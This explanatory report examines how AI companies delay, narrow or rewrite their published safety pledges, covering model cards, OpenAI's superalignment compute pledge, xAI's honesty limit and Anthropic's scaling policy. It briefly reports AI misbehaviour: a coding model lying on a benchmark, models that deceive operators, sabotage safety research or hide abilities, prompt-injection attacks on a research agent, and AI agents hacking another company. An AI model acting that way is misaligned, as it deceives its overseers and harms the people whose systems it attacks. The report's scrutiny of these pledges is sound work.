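During the gap, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. When they asked for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI acknowledged both problems, changed the model's instructions and published the details. A model card might not have predicted either behaviour, but it would have helped outsiders see what xAI had looked for. Samuel Marks, a researcher at rival Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked whether xAI had done its tests properly.

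### OpenAI's deep research

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web for many minutes and then writes a report, on 2 February 2025. It offered the tool first to customers on its Pro plan, with the Plus and Team plans to follow (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). OpenAI did not publish a system card with the launch, although it had published one for its o3-mini model two days earlier. *We're in Deep Research* objected that OpenAI had not described any red-teaming or explained why it had not.

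As Willison (2025) noted, the card arrived on 25 February, the day OpenAI opened the tool to Plus subscribers. It was on time for this larger group, who paid $20 a month, but 23 days late for Pro subscribers, who paid $200.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the company completed safety testing and internal reviews before the Pro launch on 2 February, then ran further human and automated tests before widening access. If that is accurate, OpenAI had enough results at launch to publish an interim card.

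Pro subscribers would have wanted those results before using deep research to read unfamiliar sites, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page and hope that the model obeys them. In OpenAI's tests, text attacks of this kind succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time before it added protections, and almost never afterwards. Attacks that also used images succeeded up to 18.5% of the time before the protections, and one kind still worked in 2.6% of tests afterwards. OpenAI warned that real attacks could be more advanced than its own.

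The card also let outsiders check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, still in force at the time, not to release any model above "medium" risk. For 23 days they had to take the company's word that it had, although OpenAI gave the newsletter Transformer some information about its testing when asked.

### The 20% computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and research teams within an AI company compete for it.

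The team closed after less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed six people familiar with the team, all of whom said the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its allocations every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The sources disagreed about whether the trouble began with the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 or had existed from the start.

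Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had reason to be angry with the company. But six people gave consistent accounts, Leike's public statement supports those accounts, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

It is much harder to say when OpenAI broke the pledge. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%, and gave three possible schedules. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity by July 2023:

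| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% in every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year at first, the rest at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The first reading requires four times as much compute as the others. Under the third, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing until July 2026 and still be on schedule.

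The choice of reading can determine whether later reporting shows a shortfall. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. If OpenAI's total capacity had doubled since July 2023, 1–2% of the new total would be 2–4 units in the table. That is well below the amount promised under the first reading and somewhat below the second, but above the third.

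There are good reasons to reject the third reading. According to the same investigation, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. A company that planned a large final instalment would have had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic. OpenAI disputes the claim that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

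OpenAI's one remaining argument is that it could still meet the pledge. It promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected "many teams to contribute", so compute used elsewhere in the company could count, and the four years run until July 2027. However, there is little sign of such an effort. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing". OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much compute it has spent on alignment since July 2023.

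### A missing report in 2026

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 84.6%, a large increase from Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety tests, but it did not publish them. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new, unannounced model during that week, though Google has not confirmed this.

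This is mainly a reinterpretation, and Google may have kept the promise as written, because the framework passage concerns evaluation and Google says it ran more tests. For users, the effect was much the same as a missed deadline, since they had a far more capable system and no report on it. Bankston had warned in April 2025 that Google's plan to publish a full safety report "once per model family" might leave specialised versions without results of their own.

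### Late, missing and undatable

The Gemini 2.5 Pro card, the deep research card, the Grok 4 card and xAI's framework all eventually arrived. Outsiders can measure how late each one was, compare companies, and hold the next release to the same standard.

A promised document that never appears can be easy to forget. Developers replace their models every few months, and few people are interested in a report on a superseded model, so a company that waits long enough may no longer be asked for it. The new Deep Think evaluations and the cards for Grok's earlier versions are examples of documents that never appeared.

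Neither OpenAI's 20% compute pledge nor Google's promise of a dangerous-capability report "coming soon" had a schedule, so the company can always say that the time has not come. Critics have to argue from conduct, such as OpenAI's decision to close the team that was supposed to use the compute. A schedule would have prevented most of the argument. If OpenAI had promised 5% by July 2024, its records for that month would have shown whether it had kept the promise.

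### Does a late document still serve its purpose?

A model card that comes out late can still help researchers compare models. But anyone judging whether a company should release a model needs the card by release day, because after that the public is already exposed to any risk it poses.

Transformer made this argument three days after the Gemini 2.5 Pro launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google's new model was supposedly better than theirs. Without safety results, outsiders could not tell whether it could give the same help, or even whether Google had done the tests.

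Bankston suggested two explanations for the first card's late arrival and missing results. Either Google had released the model before it finished testing, which would be a failure of safety, or it had finished testing and had a new policy of withholding results until the full launch, which would be a failure of reporting. The six-page card was consistent with both. Even a complete report in June could not show what Google had known in March unless it gave the date of each test. The lawmakers had requested those exact dates.

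Developers reasonably reply that releasing a model in stages can itself be a safety measure, because a smaller group uses it first while the company keeps testing. A report written at the end describes the version most people will use. Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in about three months, so a full report on the first would soon have been out of date. OpenAI used its 23 days for more tests and published the card before most of its paying customers could use the tool.

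This defence works better for OpenAI than for Google. The Pro plan limited how many people had access, although it selected them by willingness to pay rather than trustworthiness. Google's early release was open to developers and subscribers. By mid-April, more than two months before the expanded card appeared, the company was also making the model widely available to US college students.

Both companies also said they had tested their models before release. If so, they had results they could have published on release day. Continued testing justifies an incomplete first report, but it does not explain why there was no report. Google eventually published a short card and expanded it as the model changed, and it could have started doing so on 25 March.

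A firm deadline may also lead a company to rush and publish something thin. Meta's card for Llama 4, a model from the same spring, was about as short as Google's first card, and critics complained about its lack of detail, not its timing. But when a thin card comes out on release day, outsiders can at least ask about what is missing while the answer can still affect who uses the model. Google has since met such a deadline. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to 19 February 2026, the day Google released the model.

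## How can a company keep a pledge's words and change what they require?

Google left the wording of its promise unchanged but, by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", interpreted it so narrowly that no model card was due yet. Other companies have argued that a pledge did not cover a particular model, or that nothing had happened to trigger it. A company can also leave it unclear when the time limit for meeting a pledge starts, or redefine a term that the pledge depends on.

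Safety pledges are full of vague words and somebody has to decide what they mean, so a narrow reading is not always an evasion.

### Which models does the pledge cover?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the ground that it was "not a frontier model".

The White House commitments support this reading fairly well, because the version OpenAI signed covers only models beyond the industry frontier.

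The case against OpenAI rests on its past practice, which was not a pledge. In January 2025 it had published a system card for o3-mini, a small and inexpensive model, so customers could reasonably have expected one for GPT-4.1. The main weakness was in the commitment, which lets a company release a widely used model without a report whenever a stronger model exists.

xAI's exception is much harder to find in the text. In its safety framework of August 2025, xAI set a limit on dishonesty. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will state things it believes to be false. About a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a reported dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the model was for coding, so the limit did not apply.

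This argument has some merit, because a programming tool may rarely face the kind of conversation MASK simulates. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. A coding agent also reports what it has changed and whether its tests passed, so a programmer depends on its honesty at least as much as a chatbot's user does.

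The limit, as Gallagher describes it, has no exception for specialised models. If a company can add that exception after seeing a model's score, it can exempt any model by calling it specialised.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she places it just below the threshold, so she presumably means dishonesty. The score alone does not show whether xAI had made its model more honest or had trained it to pass the test.

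### What sets the duty off?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman wrote on X that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but was treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

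OpenAI had safeguards to stop people from misusing the model, including automated monitoring and a programme that reserved advanced capabilities for trusted users. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires misalignment safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These protect against a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

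OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards only when a model's high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. It said it had tried to clarify this in the system card. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler examined the clause and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

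OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that can hack, but only for a few minutes at a time under supervision, has little opportunity to sabotage anything. But OpenAI applied it even though, by its own account, it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so the safeguards would depend on a condition that nobody can check. OpenAI also advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Working on a long task while a person steers is different from full autonomy, but the description makes it harder to assume that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

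A company that finds its own safety rule ambiguous can follow the stricter reading until it has fixed the wording. OpenAI did this when it treated the model as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it followed the looser reading of what High required.

A similar dispute arose in September 2026 over the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI explains how it complies with the law. Under it, OpenAI assesses each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It gives each a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian news article relaying Fortune's reporting.

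OpenAI had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework. It called that framework the basis of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices line up with regulation. On this reading, work done under the Preparedness Framework also satisfies the newer document. This reading is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "critical". It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of that risk. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

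Google's Frontier Safety Framework promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google defended the upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think by saying that it ran on a model Google had already evaluated. But the promise covers performance gains even when the underlying model stays the same, and a developer can achieve large gains that way, for example by letting the model reason for longer. Google could more plausibly argue that ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark on which Deep Think far outscored Gemini 3 Pro, consists of abstract puzzles, so a higher score need not mean more dangerous abilities, but the promised evaluations were meant to find out whether it did.

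Google later said it had run further safety tests. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether these were the evaluations the framework calls for or routine product tests. If they were the required evaluations, Google kept its promise and did not need its first answer; otherwise, it may not have kept its promise.

### When does the clock start?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave partner organisations access for defensive security work. The same day, it published a system card and a separate update on the risk that the model might act against its developers' intentions.

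Critics asked whether these documents were late. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the rewrite that withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic had made a new promise in section 3.1. It would publish a discussion of how a new model affects its latest risk report in either of two situations:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any model in that report;
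- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. By 7 April many of the launch partners, a group that includes Apple, Google and Microsoft, had been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues from these dates that Anthropic probably broke the promise about public deployment and may have broken the one about internal use. Each charge depends on a few words:

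| Words in version 3.0 | Reading on which 7 April was in time | Reading on which it was late |
|---|---|---|
| "publicly deploy" | The model must be open to the public, or only the wider release of 7 April counts | Any access outside Anthropic counts |
| "determining" | The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, on 9 March or later | The 30 days start with internal use, on 24 February, and end on 25 March |
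| "significant risks" | The risk, or the increase in it, must be large | Any meaningful increase over public models is enough |

The policy does not define "publicly deploy". The critic's best evidence is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which cites this promise as the reason for discussing Mythos Preview's risks. That suggests Anthropic regarded something about the April release as a public deployment. On 7 April it announced that it had extended access to more than 40 additional organisations. If that wider access counted as public deployment, it is hard to see why the launch partners' earlier access did not.

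One commenter's simpler explanation is that the model was not publicly deployed, because members of the public could not use it, and that the paragraph in the system card may have survived from an earlier card or from a plan for a general release. Anthropic's loose wording supports this. When paraphrasing the promise, it wrote "release" where the policy has "publicly deploy". It also wrote in the card that it had decided to release the model to a few partners, but in a footnote it wrote that "the model has not been released". Anthropic had probably not settled on a meaning for "release", so the card is weaker evidence than the critic takes it to be.

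The commenter's reading is also closer to ordinary English. If it is right, the promise about public deployment did not yet apply and Anthropic published more than it had to. The critic accepted the reading as reasonable but pointed out that it would leave the policy with a rule for models that only Anthropic uses and another for models that everyone can use, but none for a model used by dozens of outside companies. Another commenter objected to this kind of defence, complaining that Anthropic repeatedly implies a commitment and then falls back on the literal text.

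The word "determining" causes a different problem. The 30 days run from Anthropic's own conclusion about the model, and the policy sets no date by which it must reach one. A company could therefore postpone the deadline indefinitely by not deciding. Anthropic had an obvious moment to decide when it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting staff use the model widely. However, the post quotes Anthropic's later admission that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally. This helps explain why it might have reached no conclusion in February, and is also a good reason to make the assessment earlier.

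Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Whether a small increase in a very low risk is "significant" depends on whether the word is read in relative or absolute terms. The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, which replied that there was a strong case that Mythos Preview met the condition. It reasoned that "above and beyond" already compares the risk with that of the public models, so even a modest risk should count if it clearly exceeds theirs. The critic was less sure, because "significant" could easily mean a large increase in absolute terms, and called the charge about internal use "iffy".

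The critic also doubted that the details mattered much for catastrophic risk. The critic argued in the post that they mattered as evidence of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist when the questions are easy, because it will later face much harder ones under similar or greater time pressure.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the post. Seven weeks after the announcement, it revised the rule for these updates in version 3.3. An internal model's risks must now "significantly exceed" those of every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, which makes clear that "significantly" applies to the increase in risk. Anthropic also removed a confusing footnote that the critic had complained about, and limited the rule for internal models to misalignment and automated research. It still has not defined "publicly deploy" or set a time limit for its determination,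 the gaps that make the duty easiest to postpone.

### What if the company rewrites the definitions?

Anthropic has also changed what its promises require by redefining terms in them. These changes are far more open than the cases above, since Anthropic lists them in a changelog and usually gives reasons. But readers who know only the name of a standard may not notice that it now requires less.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that includes protection against the theft of model weights, and Anthropic released its first model under it, Claude Opus 4, eight days later. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from those attackers. An amended footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised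 ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision on its website.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two dangers that ASL-3 addresses. For biological and similar weapons, it worried that many people would gain access to a model without safeguards. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's restrictions, than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, the danger was that an AI system would sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

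The argument about research is convincing, but the argument about weapons has a flaw. An insider who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unrestricted copy, so a single theft could produce the mass access that Anthropic feared. Anthropic could still be right that this is unlikely. The timing invites suspicion, because the company relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. When Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections, the standard required less than it would have nine days earlier.

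The threshold for automated AI research has moved more often. Anthropic classes a model that crosses it as "highly capable" and must then get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on the model. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it must also delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control.

In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers told Anthropic that this was unclear, because it could refer to either researchers' productivity or the rate at which AI improves. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the rate of improvement, which is much harder to double. If computing power and better algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean an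 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic also added another way to cross the threshold, by models replacing its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost.

Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April 2026, five days before the Mythos Preview system card. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, but Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold, arguing that AI-accelerated research had not caused the extra gains. The new wording fitted that argument because it explicitly excludes gains from more staff or computing power. But the rewrite probably did not decide the outcome, because Anthropic's main reason was that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had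 been for any earlier model.

On 8 July, version 3.4 narrowed the threshold again. Suppose that AI capabilities had never improved by more than 10 points a year before AI began to contribute to research. Suppose also that progress would now slow to 5 points without AI's help, and that AI keeps it at 10:

- Under version 3.1, Anthropic would compare 10 with the 5 points it would expect without AI. The rate has doubled, so the model could meet the threshold.
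- Under version 3.4, it must compare 10 with both the expected 5 and the earlier record of 10. The rate would have to reach 20.

Anthropic said openly that a case like this would not cross the threshold. It wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, there may be good reason to expect steady progress. That aim is coherent, but the slowdown might be temporary. If a shortage of chips were holding back progress, AI's contribution would stay hidden until the shortage ended, and Anthropic's duties would begin only after progress had jumped.

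Anthropic described version 3.1 on its website as two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

### How can outsiders tell a reinterpretation from an honest reading?

Applying a vague term honestly will sometimes produce a convenient answer, so convenience alone proves little. Four questions are more useful:

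1. Did the company state its reading before it needed it? If the reading first appears with the release it excuses, the company may have chosen it for that purpose.
2. Does the company apply the reading consistently, including when that is costly?
3. Does the reading leave the clause any work to do? If no realistic event could trigger the promise, the company has in effect withdrawn it.
4. Who decides? An interested party may reach the right answer, but others have less reason to trust it.

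Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows how the third question can favour a company. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could "significantly help" threat actors make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic conceded that on "a very literal reading" this model and many others already gave such help, because they make people more productive in general. It rejected that reading, saying it was looking for a much larger change, like constant access to a world-leading expert. It also said it would probably revise the policy.

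The literal reading would have made the threshold useless, since models with no unusual abilities would have crossed it. Anthropic was also the only one of the companies to tell readers that the text contradicted its reading. It then revised the text in version 3.3, so that a model crosses the threshold only if it can substitute for scarce specialists. The revision did not entirely favour the company, because it also lowered the required level of harm to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But Anthropic judged its own model by the new reading before it changed the text.

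The first three questions give mixed results for the other cases:

| The company's reading | Did the company state it before it needed it? | Does its other conduct fit? | What the clause still requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" | Partly: the 2023 text already limited its scope | No: o3-mini had a system card | Reports on the most powerful models |
| The honesty limit does not cover a coding model | No sign of it | Unclear: there is only one case | A limit for general-purpose models |
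| GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards only with long-range autonomy | No: it appeared in that model's system card | No: OpenAI was cautious about the threshold itself | Very little until OpenAI can measure autonomy |
| Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations covered Deep Think | No: Google gave it when asked | Doubtful: Google says it ran more tests | New evaluations for new underlying models |
| ASL-3 security excludes sophisticated insiders | Yes, by eight days | No conflict known | Protection against outsiders and less capable insiders |

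OpenAI's reading of the Preparedness Framework is the least convincing, because it appeared just when the company needed it and would mean the clause requires almost nothing.

The table omits "publicly deploy" because Anthropic has never said how it interprets the phrase. This falls short of the intention it stated in October 2024 to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities" in future. Anthropic said this after admitting that, on one interpretation, its policy had required an amendment before it replaced some of its test tasks.

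In every case, the company itself decides what its pledge requires. Anthropic assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The same officer judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, and Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this judgement is hard to show to outsiders. Such judgements can be harder to make impartially when crossing a threshold would be burdensome. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

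Anthropic promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could in principle judge when the Mythos Preview discussion was due, but Anthropic has not said it would accept the reviewer's interpretation over its own.

A court may rule on what some of OpenAI's public statements meant. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over a July incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The suit does not concern the disputed clause about GPT-5.3-Codex.

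### Could the companies have been more precise?

The best general defence of vague pledges is that nobody can write precise ones for a technology that changes this fast. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and concedes that they may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues similarly about legislation. According to Gallagher, he thinks that policymakers cannot define the best standards while the technology moves so quickly, and that technologists should take the lead.

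Anthropic's own tests are good evidence for this view. It used to give models a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not dramatically speed up AI research. By April 2026, Mythos Preview and the models just before it had beaten the human benchmarks on every task, so the tasks could no longer show that a model lacked that ability. A pledge tied to those scores would have taken effect for models that, in Anthropic's judgement, could not replace its researchers.

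Flexibility leaves outsiders with little to hold the company to. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, observed that because version 3.0 relies on flexibility and strong arguments, and Anthropic can change it at any time, its central principle is trust. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably should not write the technical standards, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She points to financial accounting, where an expert non-profit body sets the rules and a government regulator oversees it.

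The defence also covers fewer of these disputes than it seems to. It applies to "material increase", "significant risks" and the threshold for automated research, which all depend on abilities that nobody has measured well. It does not apply to questions about the company's own conduct, such as whether giving 50 companies access is a public deployment, how many days a developer has to assess a model its staff already use, or whether an honesty limit covers coding models. The company can answer these without knowing anything about its next model.

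Anthropic has shown that it can word its pledges precisely. In version 3.4 it specified that a risk report must describe its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It also promised to share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, where it had previously promised to share them with all regular-clearance staff. The reports may now reach fewer people, but anyone inside the company can check whether Anthropic has kept the new promise.

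## When have AI companies openly withdrawn or rewritten a pledge?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which was to stop training or deploying a model whenever it lacked strong enough safeguards. It published its reasons with the new text, version 3.0. OpenAI had publicly rewritten its Preparedness Framework ten months earlier, and in August 2026 it said it would rewrite the framework again, this time to make it stricter.

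### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risks acceptable. The policy paired each capability threshold with a set of safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

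Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote weakened this promise. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made the exception much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

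Anthropic has described its old promise in two incompatible ways. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the earlier policy bound the company "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but the footnote contradicts this. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the old promises "implied unilateral commitments", which makes them sound weaker than they do in the opening of version 2.2. Williams and Freund report that many readers thought the promise to pause was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

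### What replaced the promise to pause

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the old policy's stronger promises are now recommendations.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic delays only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
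| Competitors are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards from a high starting point | Anthropic starts lower, and adds safeguards if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more dangerous future models | A recommendation for the industry |
| Safeguards described in advance | For two levels beyond current models | For the next level only |
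| A model can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate threshold |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company still commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections. The rewrite weakened only Anthropic's promises about more capable models.

The remaining promise to delay applies to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. What Anthropic must do when it is about to develop such a model depends on its competitors:

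| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have such models or soon will, and strong evidence exists that all of them can contain the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
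| Competitors have such models or soon will, and at least one cannot show that it can contain the risk | No duty to delay |
| Not enough information to tell | Use its best judgement |

Anthropic was worried about the third situation when it rewrote the policy. That situation may also be the most dangerous, because several companies would have very powerful models and at least one would lack good safeguards.

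Even the promise to delay while in the lead can stop applying before the safeguards are ready. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest competitor and needs nine months to finish its safeguards. It has to delay at first, but the competitor starts to catch up. After four or five months, Anthropic may no longer believe its lead is significant, and it can go ahead with the safeguards unfinished.

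Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February, mostly to adjust thresholds and reporting rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the latest version and keeps the appendix on competitors. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November was a risk report from August.

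### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that no single company controls the total risk from AI. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

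This argument depends on whether Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping. Williams and Freund largely accept it, but they point out that governments might have acted if Anthropic had paused, because a company giving up revenue over the danger of its own model would be hard to ignore. They expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They also think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. Karnofsky thought that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

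A footnote in Anthropic's old policy already let it carry on if a careless competitor was close behind, so the competition argument alone does not explain why it needed a new policy. Williams and Freund argue that relying on the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

Karnofsky similarly complained about the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it could have to build very expensive safeguards or stop work. If that pressure made its assessors lean towards finding that a model had not yet crossed the threshold, the public would get a misleading picture of the risk.

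If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should be more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold now that doing so has milder consequences. It has since made one such admission. On 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted by Zinner, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This fits Karnofsky's account, but Anthropic was also under other pressures to disclose. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, had published its findings on the company's acceleration five days earlier, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to be frank about risks.

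Karnofsky also argued that the old standards were too hard to meet. Anthropic had found that its ASL-3 protections took a lot of work to build, and he claimed that no one could currently reach the highest security level on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. This is a good reason not to promise that level of security by a particular date, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

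Anthropic also found lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid", so it now asks for strong arguments instead. The change could well produce better safeguards, but outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument.

### What Anthropic added

The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months. Unlike a system card, it covers all of the company's public models together, and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

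Readers can also learn about changes to the policy from the reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on amendments since the previous report, including the new thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

Another new requirement is outside review of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It sees a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. The weakness is that Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its own officers, board or trust decide whether a report is heavily redacted.

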